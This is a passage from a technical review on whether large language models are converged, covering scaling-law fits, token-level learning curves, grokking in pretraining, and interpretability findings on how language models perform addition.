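Both sets of constants share an assumption that matters here. Because the data term contains only $D$, two models trained on the same amount of text get the same gap, however different their sizes. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two large grids of training runs. The formula was accurate in the middle of each grid, but it misjudged the loss when a model had very little or very much data for its size. They replaced it with

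$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}\right)^{k},$$

where the extra exponent $k$ lets size and data interact. In their data, increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. In other words, larger models gain more from extra text.

Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, fitted an equivalent formula while comparing ordinary transformers with a modified design. For ordinary transformers, with $n$ the parameters in hundreds of millions and $d$ the tokens in tens of billions, it is

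$$L = 0.5 + \left(P^{3.75} + Q^{3.75}\right)^{1/3.75}, \qquad P = 1.75\,n^{-0.112}, \qquad Q = 1.40\,d^{-0.126}.$$

Here $P$ is the size term and $Q$ is the data term, so the gap is now this loss minus the loss with $Q$ set to zero. The table applies all three versions to Chinchilla and to two of Meta's open models, which trained on similar amounts of text but differ fiftyfold in size.

| Model | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Gap, 2022 constants | Gap, corrected constants | Gap, with interaction |
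|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 70B | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.16 | 0.075 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 0.08 | 0.032 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 0.08 | 0.031 | 0.07 |

The first two versions put the Llama models equally far from their floors. The version with an interaction term puts the larger model about three times as far from its floor as the smaller one. If that is right, the largest models may be the least converged, even when developers train them on the same text as smaller models in the same family.

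All of these figures are extrapolations. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs stopped at about 500 billion tokens, while the Llama models were trained on thirty times as many, with different text and a different tokenizer. Huang and colleagues fitted their constants to models with at most 271 million parameters. The constants predicted the losses of a 778-million-parameter model to within 0.3%, but Llama 3.1 405B is about 500 times as large as that model. Huang and colleagues also say their data do not precisely determine the floor $E$.

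The errors can be as large as the gap. When Videau and colleagues used the version without interaction to predict longer training runs, it was off by 2.0% on average on one grid and 1.4% on the other. On a loss of 2, that is 0.03 to 0.04 nats. So the table is good evidence that the gap is small, but it isn't precise enough to show whether Llama 3 8B could still improve by 0.02 nats or 0.06.

Closing a gap of 0.03 nats would raise the probability that the model gives to the correct token by about 3% on (geometric) average. With the corrected constants, each doubling of the data removes 22% of the remaining gap. Training Llama 3 8B on 30 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would therefore lower its loss by only 0.007 nats, and shrinking the gap to a tenth would take about 540 times as much text. However, the average gap would be the same if one token in a hundred still had three nats to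 gain and the rest had none. Some abilities could therefore be far from finished while most are nearly complete.

Experiments on small models support the idea that loss keeps falling for a very long time. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) calls converged performance on massive text datasets "probably a misnomer". Its smallest model, with 15 million parameters, was still far from saturated. The paper takes 500 billion tokens as a lower bound on that model's convergence point, which is more than 33,000 tokens per parameter.

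Huang and colleagues trained a 134-million-parameter model for up to four passes over its data, or about 1,000 tokens per parameter in total. The loss was 2.348 after three passes and 2.340 after four, with a full learning-rate decay in both cases.

### What developers do now

Hoffmann and colleagues' optimum accounts only for training compute. A model with $N$ parameters also uses roughly $2N$ operations for each token it processes after training, so a smaller model saves compute for as long as people use it. With the compute that a 70-billion-parameter model needs for one answer, a developer can generate almost nine from an 8-billion-parameter model and look for a correct one among them.

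Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, calculated the best model size and training length when the compute for both training and generating answers counts. They fitted their formulas to 106 checkpoints, the largest with 901 million parameters, and found that the best choice shifted to much smaller models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained some models in this range, and these beat models optimized for training compute alone when both had the same compute for generating answers. The models tested were far smaller than frontier models, but the incentive to train smaller models for longer applies to any developer with many users.

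Current practice reflects it. Huang and colleagues surveyed 257 base models, meaning models as they stand after pretraining, and found the following medians.

| Models | Median tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| Dense, under 1 billion parameters | about 6,800 |
| Dense, 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 |
| Dense, 10 to 100 billion | 210 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 1,640 per active parameter |

A dense model uses all of its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. Its active parameters, the ones used for a single token, may be a small fraction of the total.

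According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of analyses from a research group that tracks AI development, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open-weight models grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to August 2025. By then, recent models had about 20 times Chinchilla's ratio.

Whether a mixture-of-experts model counts as undertrained can depend on whether its training tokens are divided by active or total parameters. Epoch AI lists Kimi K2 at 484 tokens per active parameter and 15.5 per total parameter, which is either 24 times Chinchilla's ratio of 20 or slightly below it. DeepSeek-V3 has 400 and 22. Chinchilla's ratio came from dense models, so it isn't a reliable standard for either count.

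The ratio of training tokens to parameters in the survey also falls as dense models get larger. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 39 tokens per parameter, only about twice the compute-optimal ratio. The largest dense models are much less overtrained than small open models, which are heavily overtrained.

There is little public information about how long closed frontier models are trained relative to their size. Huang and colleagues could include only models whose reports state both the parameter count and the token count, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google appear not to have disclosed both figures for their current flagship models. Heavy use gives these companies a reason to overtrain, but large models need enormous amounts of text to reach a high ratio of tokens to parameters. Outsiders who estimate how far past compute-optimal these models are trained are inferring it from open models.

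### Three senses of "converged"

These figures measure how much text a model has seen, but toy-model research raises the question of whether the model's internal mechanism has finished forming. People use "converged" loosely for at least three conditions.

- **Past the compute-optimal ratio.** The developers used more tokens than would give the lowest loss for their training budget. Llama 3 8B passes this test more than ninetyfold.
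- **At a loss plateau.** Further training barely lowers the loss.
- **With a settled mechanism.** Further training no longer changes how the model carries out a task.

A model's loss can keep falling well past the compute-optimal (Chinchilla) ratio of training tokens to parameters. Huang and colleagues' 134-million-parameter model was at about 50 times that ratio, and its loss was still falling.

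A plateau in the loss doesn't guarantee that the mechanism has settled. In Nanda and colleagues' addition network, the training and test losses barely moved between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while the generalizing circuit was forming. Loss can also keep falling after a network has settled on an algorithm, because the network can lower it just by producing larger logits.

A decaying learning rate can produce a plateau by itself. As the rate approaches zero at the end of a run, the weights almost stop moving, even if the model still has more to learn. A flat loss curve over the last few thousand steps is therefore poor evidence of convergence. A better test would be to resume training at a learning rate high enough for the model to keep learning and check whether the circuits change.

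Interpretability research studies a model's mechanisms, and we can't determine from a token count whether those have settled. A high ratio of training tokens to parameters makes it more plausible that common skills have stopped changing, because the model has trained on so many examples of them. But the studies behind these scaling laws measured losses and benchmark scores and did not examine circuits.

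### Repeated data

The toy networks also differ from language models in how often they see each example. Language model developers repeat some text, but usually only a few times. Chinchilla's training run went through its copy of Wikipedia 3.4 times and its main web collection 1.24 times, but covered only 13% of the available code. As good text becomes scarce, developers increasingly train on their best sources several times.

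Repeating text a few times works almost as well as adding new text. Huang and colleagues trained a 134-million-parameter model on 12.5 tokens per non-embedding parameter, and its loss after one pass was 2.693. Three more passes over the same text lowered the loss to 2.548, while one pass over four times as much distinct text gave 2.528, so repetition gave 88% of the reduction in loss that fresh text did. When they started with 100 tokens per non-embedding parameter, the losses were almost equal, at 2.390 for four passes and 2.389 for fresh text. Even with the least data, held-out loss was still falling on the fourth pass for every model size.

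Their formula for the value of repeats counts $U$ distinct tokens seen $R$ times as

$$D_{\text{effective}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-(R-1)/R^*}\right)\right]$$

fresh tokens. The constant $R^*$ sets how quickly repeats lose their value, and it is about 14.6 for a model with 100 distinct tokens per parameter. According to the formula, even endless repetition would then be worth no more than 15.6 passes' worth of fresh text. Huang and colleagues tested at most four epochs, and the formula makes no allowance for overfitting, so the exact limit is doubtful.

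But the limit shows that "undertrained" is ambiguous. A model could converge on its own dataset, as the toy networks did, and still have loss that fresh text would remove. The data term in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula measures how far a model is from the loss it would reach with unlimited fresh text, not how far it is from converging on the text it was given.

Four epochs is also far fewer than the 40,000 the addition network trained for. If a language model benefits nearly as much from a fourth pass over its text as it would from new text, it has not memorised most of that text. We therefore have little reason to expect moderate repetition to cause grokking in pretraining, though passages that occur hundreds of times could be an exception.

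### Reinforcement learning

Developers now follow a frontier model's pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The tasks are much narrower than predicting all kinds of text. A typical example is solving mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and the model may attempt each problem many times.

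In these respects, reinforcement learning is closer to the toy setting, and performance can level off in a way that pretraining loss does not. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) describes the share of problems solved as an S-shaped function of compute, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then flattens towards a ceiling. A large model may therefore come closest to a plateau during reinforcement learning, on the tasks it covers.

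The plateau is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks. Khatri and colleagues found that the height of the ceiling depended on the training recipe, so a model that has stopped improving under one recipe might improve further under another. Many methods also learn by comparing several answers to the same problem. If the model gets them all right or all wrong, that problem no longer provides a training signal. Scores can then flatten because the signal has run out, even if the model still solves problems with a mixture of good methods and shortcuts.

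In the addition network, weight decay kept simplifying the solution after the answers were already correct. It is an open question whether anything in reinforcement learning has the same effect. Because a score that has reached its ceiling can't show further simplification, a researcher would have to compare the circuits for one of the trained skills at several checkpoints, including some from well after the score stopped rising.

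## Do parts of a language model converge while the rest is still learning?

Estimates of how much further a frontier model's loss could fall are averages over all kinds of text, so they don't show which predictions have stopped improving. In the language models that researchers have followed closely, predictions of common words settled early, while predictions of rare words kept changing after the average loss had flattened. Even finished models contain some tokens that were barely trained. It is less clear whether the mechanisms behind the predictions settle in the same order, because most of these studies did not look for circuits.

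### One average, many learning curves

A pattern affects the average loss in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose a skill lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in 100,000. Even if the model learned the whole skill in a single step, the average loss would fall by only 0.00002 nats. A smooth loss curve could therefore consist of many abrupt changes at different times. Barez and colleagues describe one such hypothesis, the quantisation model of neural scaling, in which models learn discrete units of ability and the total looks smooth because some units are needed far more often than others.

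*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) trained a 124-million-parameter model five times with different random seeds and recorded its predictions for each of one million held-out tokens at 222 checkpoints per run. Each run covered 33 billion tokens, counting about six passes over the data. That is roughly 265 tokens per parameter, well past the compute-optimal ratio.

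They measured surprisal, which is the loss on one token in bits. A token's "age of acquisition" was the point in training when its smoothed surprisal curve first fell halfway from chance to its lowest value. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, chance is about 15.6 bits. If the curve's lowest value was 3.6 bits, the model acquired the token when the curve first fell to 9.6 bits.

A token's frequency in the training data explained 76% of the variation in when a model learned it (its age of acquisition). Frequent tokens also ended at lower surprisal, fluctuated less in the last quarter of training and varied less between runs, but frequency explained only 20–27% of the variation in these three measures.

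The text the models generated changed in a similar order. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, the models repeated common phrases, and 86.5% of their completions contained "of the first". Chang and colleagues describe the models as learning short, common sequences early, then gradually refining rarer ones. They warn that this refinement can continue after the average loss has levelled off.

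Some of the late changes were large. Of the million examples, 269 were in both the top 5% for forgetting during training and the lowest 5% for final surprisal. In 92% of these, surprisal suddenly rose by more than 2.5 bits and later recovered. A researcher who studied a checkpoint during such a rise could conclude that the model lacked an ability it had earlier and would soon regain.

The curve for a given token tended to have similar peaks and dips in all five runs, so these changes were not just noise. But the runs agreed less about rare tokens. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) even reports that models from different seeds ended up agreeing less about infrequent tokens than they had at the start of training, while agreement about frequent tokens stabilised at a fairly high level.

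A stable prediction is only indirect evidence of a stable mechanism. Chang and colleagues point out that a model could assign a word the same surprisal at two points in training, first based on the word's overall frequency and later based on its context.

### Tokens that training hardly touched

The extreme case comes from the vocabulary. Developers usually choose a model's tokens before training by running a separate algorithm on a sample of text. If the sample differs from the training data, the vocabulary will include tokens that rarely or never appear in training. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) looked for such tokens in a wide range of finished models.

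Their method relies on how training updates the embeddings. In models with separate input and output embeddings, a token's input vector receives a gradient only when the token occurs in a batch. Otherwise, weight decay shrinks the vector towards zero, or it stays near its starting value, which is usually small. An unusually short vector therefore suggests that the model has rarely seen the token. For models that share one set of embeddings, they compared each token's vector with those of tokens known to be unused. They then tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with repetitive prompts that would make a model very likely to produce the token if it were normally trained. They counted a token as under-trained if the model always gave it a probability below 1%.

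Typically, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary failed this test. Llama 3 8B was heavily overtrained but still had 556 confirmed failures in a vocabulary of 128,256. Pythia 6.7B was trained on a fiftieth as much text and had 14 in a vocabulary of about 50,000.

The main reason is probably how well the vocabulary matched the training data. Pythia's tokenizer was built from the same dataset the model was trained on. The open model OLMo v1.7 7B used essentially the same tokenizer but different training data, and Land and Bartolo confirmed 178 under-trained tokens in that model. Training longer on the same data does not help with a token that the data do not contain.

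Tokens vary continuously in how well trained they are, with under-trained tokens at one extreme. OLMo's training data are public, so Land and Bartolo could compare their measures of under-training with how often each token occurred, and the two were closely related across ten orders of magnitude. Similarly, *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) found that the vectors for the 100 most frequent words settled significantly faster than those for the next 100. At the end of training, most of the less frequent words' vectors still correlated with their random starting values. Some of the structure researchers find in those vectors therefore comes from the starting values rather than from training.

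Newer detection methods depend less on assumptions about embeddings. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes GlitchMiner, a 2025 method that searches for tokens that make the model's next prediction as uncertain as possible. The paper itself examines what appears to be the opposite problem, in which groups of ethically concerning tokens seem to have been so common in Qwen2.5-1.5B's training data that they dominate parts of its output weights.

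### Grokking without repeated examples

If different abilities develop at different times, each might go through its own version of grokking while the average loss falls smoothly. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for this in ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion total parameters. Because OLMoE was trained on its data roughly once, they needed new definitions of memorisation and generalisation.

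They called a training passage memorised from step $t^*$ if, at every later checkpoint $t$,

$$\ell(t) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad |\ell(t)-\ell(T)| \le \delta.$$

Here $\ell(t)$ is the model's average loss on the passage and $T$ is the final checkpoint. They set $\delta$ to 0.05 and chose $\varepsilon$ separately for each subject so that 20–25% of passages qualified before the end of training.

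This is a much weaker condition than memorisation in a toy network. In their sensitivity check, Li and colleagues used values of $\varepsilon$ from 1.5 to 2.0. A loss of 1.5 nats means the model gives the correct token a probability of about 22% on (geometric) average, whereas a model reciting a passage from memory would give it close to 100%. They acknowledge that a passage can even meet this condition before the model has trained on it. In the addition network, doing well on an example before training on it would count as generalisation.

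To measure generalisation, Li and colleagues lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. They grouped the test questions by when the model began to get them consistently right, and matched each group with training passages on similar subjects. In the four mathematics pairs they show, accuracy on the questions jumped after the loss on the matching passages had levelled off. The delay tended to be longer for passages whose loss levelled off later. They therefore describe grokking in pretraining as local, with different groups of data going through it at different times.

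Li and colleagues also measured two properties of the pathways that the memorised passages took through the model. At each layer, a small component called a router chooses the experts for each token. A passage's pathway is the list of its most heavily used experts at each layer.

- **Pathway distance** is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one passage's pathway into another's. If two passages use the same experts except for one substitution in the last layer, the distance is 1.
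- **Pathway consistency** describes how smoothly a single passage moves through the layers. The router has a vector for each expert. For each layer, they averaged these vectors, weighted by how much the passage used each expert, and compared the averages in neighbouring layers by the angle between them.

The second measure assumes that router vectors in neighbouring layers are comparable, although each layer has its own experts.

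After the loss on a group of passages had settled, the model's pathways for passages on the same subject became more alike and more consistent. The distance between these pathways fell most in the early layers and rose in the final layer. The distance between pathways for mathematics and code passages showed no steady trend, which suggests that the model was developing shared processing for related texts rather than sending all text along the same route.

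Both measures tracked test accuracy closely, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.98 for pathway distance. But the correlations came from at most ten checkpoints, all from the period when accuracy was rising, and any two quantities that each move steadily in one direction will correlate strongly. The delays are also hard to interpret, because the analysis focused on questions that the model eventually answered consistently, and grouping them by when that began guarantees a jump at that point. Muckatira and colleagues add that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether the effect comes from pretraining alone.

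In their own grammar study, they trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens, without fine-tuning, and tested them on pairs such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model was correct if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. For five grammatical phenomena, models of the main size reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 steps earlier on pairs whose critical phrase had occurred in the training text than on the other pairs. For a sixth phenomenon, there was no delay.

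Random splits of the same sizes did not reproduce these delays, but random splits do not control for word frequency. Phrases that occur word for word in a corpus probably contain more common words, and Chang and colleagues' results suggest that a model would learn those earlier anyway. The delays might therefore reflect frequency rather than a change from memorising to generalising.

Muckatira and colleagues excluded 46 of the benchmark's 67 test sets, 19 because the model did well on them almost immediately and 27 because it did not reach 80% on them within 2,000 steps. So at the same checkpoint, the model had largely learned some grammatical rules and was still failing at others.

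Is this the same phenomenon as grokking in toy networks? The table compares the three settings.

| | Addition network | Grammar study | OLMoE study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the training data | Loss near zero on about 3,800 sums | 80% accuracy when the phrase occurred in training | Fairly low, stable loss on a passage |
| Generalising | Low loss on unseen sums | 80% accuracy on other phrases | Consistently correct benchmark answers after fine-tuning |
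| Internal change | A known algorithm replaces memorised answers | Some attention heads attend more to the relevant word | Related passages use more similar experts |

The resemblance is fairly loose. Neither language-model study identified separate memorising and general circuits, so neither shows that one kind replaced the other. The OLMoE study does support a narrower claim, relevant to interpretability, that how a model processes a group of texts can keep changing after its loss on them has stopped falling.

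### Longer training does not always produce a general method

More training may not turn every unfinished ability into a clean algorithm. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained small transformers on single-digit addition and subtraction but left out the four expressions that combine 5 and 7 (5+7, 7+5, 5−7 and 7−5). They then tested each model ten times on each of these expressions. The smallest model, with about 1,460 parameters, got all 40 attempts right, while the larger ones got none. They also trained their largest model, with 10.6 million parameters, for 1.5 million iterations, and it still got none.

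This shows that a memorised solution can last a very long time, but the extended run was a poor test of grokking. Its learning rate was one millionth, a tenth of the rate in the main experiment. With the optimiser Barron and White appear to have used, weight decay shrinks the weights at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting of 0.1. Decay alone would have shrunk the weights by about 14% over the whole run, a reduction that would take about 150 steps in Nanda and colleagues' addition network.

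The training set also had only 196 expressions, which may be below Varma and colleagues' critical dataset size, in which case more training would not help. Even the successful small model had not learned arithmetic in general. It scored 0% on addition and 4.75% on subtraction when tested on problems with numbers up to 19, excluding those with only single-digit numbers.

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) had more success with very long training and examined the resulting circuits. Their composition task requires a model to combine two facts. For example, from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", it should work out when Barack's wife was born. They trained a transformer on 40,000 artificial facts and on combinations of 95% of them. The other 5% appeared only individually.

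The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but could then answer at most 9.2% of new combinations of the facts in the 95% group. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all of them. It scored zero on combinations of the remaining facts, even after two million steps.

The circuit explains this difference. The lower layers look up the first fact and find Michelle, and the upper layers then look up her year of birth. The model therefore needs a copy of the second fact in its upper layers, but training stores a fact there only if it was the second step in a training example. A fact that appeared only on its own is stored only in the lower layers, so the model can't use it for the second step.

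In a second task, the model compared two entities, for example by age. It could look up both facts in parallel in the lower layers, so it needed only one stored copy of each. Here long training produced a circuit that worked for every fact the model knew, including those that had appeared only on their own. The circuit from the first task also generalised, but not to those facts.

The mix of data largely determined how long the model took to learn to combine facts. Wang and colleagues varied the ratio of combined facts to single facts in the training data. When this ratio was 18, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it finished fitting the training set, so there was hardly any delay. Increasing the amount of data at a fixed ratio made little difference.

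They attribute this to efficiency. At a ratio of 7.2, memorising 38,000 facts and their combinations means storing about 312,000 items, whereas the general circuit needs at most two copies of each fact, or 76,000 items. The gap grows as the ratio rises.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, repeated the composition task with transformers that reuse the same weights at different layers, so the second reasoning step can use facts stored for the first. These models did eventually learn to combine facts that had appeared only on their own in training, after about a million steps. With more varied training data, which also included combinations that used each of those facts in both positions, the models found the same reasoning path within 300,000 steps.

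One experiment by He and colleagues shows that accuracy alone can be misleading. When they added combinations that used those facts only in the second position, accuracy still rose late, as in grokking. But the model's middle layers no longer contained the intermediate answer (Michelle, in the example), so it was using some other method. It also failed to combine new facts with old ones after further training, which models with the intended circuit could partly do.

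### Where toy findings are most likely to transfer

Findings from converged toy models should transfer best to skills that a language model's training exercised often and in varied ways, and worst to behaviours that training rarely required, which may include dangerous ones. This is an inference, since none of these studies tested it directly.

Common predictions settle earlier in training and vary less between seeds, so a circuit found for a common skill is more likely to last. Heavy overtraining should extend this to rarer skills. A pattern that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about 300 times in Pythia's training run and 15,000 times in a run of 15 trillion tokens. Some patterns will still be too rare to settle in any run.

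The variety of training examples also affects whether a model learns a general method. The models in Barron and White's study were trained repeatedly on the same 196 expressions, and most of them learned no rule that covered the missing four. In the composition task, a general method appeared sooner when each fact occurred in more combinations. A language model might therefore use a general circuit to combine facts about a famous person, but have no such circuit for someone who appears only once or twice in its training data.

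A rare behaviour may not need its own circuit, though. It may rely on components that the model uses all the time, just as a new sentence can follow a familiar grammatical rule. Those components could then be well developed even if the behaviour almost never occurred in training. Frequent skills may also consist of many special cases, with no single algorithm for a researcher to find.

A direct test would be to track the circuits for common and rare skills of similar difficulty across one model's checkpoints, and see whether the circuits for rare skills are still changing after those for common skills have stopped.

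## Do language models add numbers the way the toy networks do?

Language models add numbers partly the way the toy network does. Several represent numbers with periodic features like the toy network's, and they need these features to add. They also estimate the rough size of the answer, which the toy network never had to do. Nobody has shown exactly how they combine the features. Most of the difference probably comes from the task and the data rather than from stopping training early.

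### What a match would look like

Addition is the most direct comparison available because researchers know the toy network's algorithm in detail. If a language model used the same algorithm, researchers should find that it represents numbers as points on circles and has components that multiply the sines and cosines to get the position of the sum. Accuracy should also drop sharply when they delete the circles, but not when they delete most other things.

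A language model would still need some record of a sum's size, because ordinary sums don't wrap round. On a circle with period 10, 36 sits 6/10 of the way round and 59 sits 9/10. Adding them gives 15/10 of a turn, which ends at 5/10, so 36 + 59 ends in 5. On a circle with period 100, the sum sits at 95/100, but so would 195. Sums of two-digit numbers go up to 198, so these circles alone can't always determine the answer.

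### Periodic features that the models need

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) on sums of two numbers up to 260. The model then got 99.74% of unseen sums right. They recorded how much each attention and MLP layer raised the logit of every possible answer, and split these patterns into waves of different periods. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For 15 + 93, for example, one MLP layer raised the logits of all even numbers. Long waves raised the logits of answers of about the right size.

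Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model needed these waves by removing the long ones or the short ones (periods of roughly 10 or less) from different parts of the network.

| Waves removed | From attention and MLPs | From attention only | From MLPs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (rough size) | 5.9% correct | 99.1% | 35.9% |
| Short (remainders) | 27.1% correct | 78.4% | 98.1% |

The errors fit this division of labour. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually had the right last digit. Without short waves in attention, its answers were off by less than 6.

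Fine-tuning on one task makes a language model more like a toy network, so these results might not describe ordinary pretrained models. But Zhou and colleagues found similar peaks in GPT-J and Phi-2, which they prompted with four worked examples instead of fine-tuning. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied addition further in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, also without fine-tuning. The three models scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively, on sums of numbers from 0 to 99.

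Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the activations for a number $a$ as

$$\mathrm{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$, which they fitted to the data, places these nine values in the model's activation space. The plain $a$ at the start turns the circles into a helix, like a spiral staircase on which height gives a number's size and the direction you face gives its remainder.

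They then ran GPT-J on a sum with the first number changed, and replaced the activations at that number with the helix's approximation of the activations for the original number. If the helix contains what the model uses, the logit of the original answer should rise. At the best layer, it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they restored the model's real activations. The nine directions that captured most of the variation in the activations gave 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms gave 3.09. Deleting the helix from the activations did about as much damage as deleting all the activations at that position.

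In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplication that the trigonometric identities require. They say Nanda and colleagues had not isolated that step in the toy network either. So there is good evidence that GPT-J represents numbers as helices and uses them to add, but weak evidence for the multiplication step that would make its algorithm the same as the toy network's.

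The causal tests matter because periodic peaks alone show very little. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, replaced every number in a training corpus with one drawn at random, preserving only how often each number occurred. A transformer trained on this text still had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in its number embeddings, but a linear probe on those embeddings identified the last digit no better than chance. An LSTM (an older kind of network) trained on the original text had a stronger period-10 peak than a transformer, yet a probe on its embeddings also did no better than chance.

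### Narrow rules and parallel paths

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) described the same kind of computation very differently. They studied all four arithmetic operations in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two Llama 3 models. In Llama 3 8B, they found a circuit with an average faithfulness of 0.96, then narrowed it to about 200 MLP neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each layer of the second half of the network.

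Most of these neurons seemed to follow a narrow rule. One was active on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded when an operand was even or fell within a certain range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. Each neuron slightly raises the logit of the correct answer, and the model answers correctly if the combined increase is large enough. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

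To test a rule, they switched off all the neurons that followed it. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and fell less on other problems. When the model got a problem wrong, the matching neurons gave the correct answer less support, although there were slightly more of them than on problems it got right. Its mistakes were therefore not due to a shortage of rules.

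Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in 2024, computes 36 + 59 using two parallel paths. Researchers traced these paths by training a sparse, easier-to-interpret replacement for the model's MLP layers and following which features activated which.

- **Rough size.** A feature for adding something near 57 activates one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. This activates a feature for sums near 92.
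- **Last digit.** Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, and this activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

Neither path is enough by itself, but together they favour 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which does not match the paths the researchers found.

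The table entry for 6 + 9 also activates when the text doesn't write out a sum, as in lists of astronomical measurements and citations of the journal *Polymer*, where adding volume 36 to 1959 gives the publication year, 1995. When researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the model uses the feature, and suggests that at least part of the adding mechanism is general, even though the mechanism consists of many small rules.

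### Two descriptions of the same neurons

These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Suppose a neuron is active when the sum ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would say it follows a rule about remainders, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe its input as a wave with period 10, and both would be correct. Similarly, a rule about a range of answers serves much the same purpose as Zhou and colleagues' long waves or Haiku's rough-size path.

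The remaining disagreement is whether the neurons work together as one algorithm or implement a loose collection of rules. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence so far in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that are central to addition. Switching these off cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer's MLP left it at 86%.

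Each neuron has its own pattern, as in a bag of heuristics. But the 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to a plane of the same period. Within a group, each neuron contributes a vector whose length depends on how active the neuron is, and these vectors add up to one that points at the answer's position on the circle. Because the neurons compute the answer only as a group, they are closer to an algorithm than a set of unrelated rules would be.

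The neurons Feucht and colleagues studied may also do some of the missing multiplication. Llama's MLPs multiply two separate readings of the residual stream. When the task involved months, weekdays or hours, one reading responded to the first input and the other to the second in about 17 of the 28 neurons. The trigonometric identities need products that combine the two inputs in this way. For plain addition, however, both readings responded to both numbers, and the study does not show that the neurons compute the identities.

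The periodic account still doesn't fit some of Haiku's features, such as those for answers that begin with 9 or 95. Using only the 28 neurons reduced accuracy mostly on sums of two large numbers, so other neurons in the layer probably help with size.

The most surprising result is that Llama finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 in base ten to get 14, which later layers convert into February. This task is much closer to the toy one because it is addition modulo 12. Llama also represents the names of months on a circle, so the obvious prediction from toy models is that it would rotate around that circle. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from "6+8=" into questions about months, the model answered "February" about as often as it normally gets such questions right. Copying in the other direction made it answer 14, or sometimes 114.

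The toy model clearly failed to predict the mechanism, even though the representation looked right. This is probably because Llama could reuse a method of addition it had already learned well, while a network trained on only one task has nothing to reuse. Llama was also surprisingly bad at explicit modular arithmetic with moduli 7, 12 and 24, so the failure isn't just due to how questions about months are worded.

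### Carrying makes ordinary addition a different task

Longer numbers require carrying, which has no counterpart in modular addition with one symbol per number. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and effectively rounds it down to get the carry. At a given digit, the potential is

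$$\Phi = \sum_{j\geq 1} \frac{r_j}{10^j}$$

where $r_j$ is the sum of the digits in the column $j$ places to the right. For the tens digit of 36 + 59, the only column to the right adds up to 15, so $\Phi = 1.5$ and the carry is 1. The tens column adds up to 8, and the carry makes it 9.
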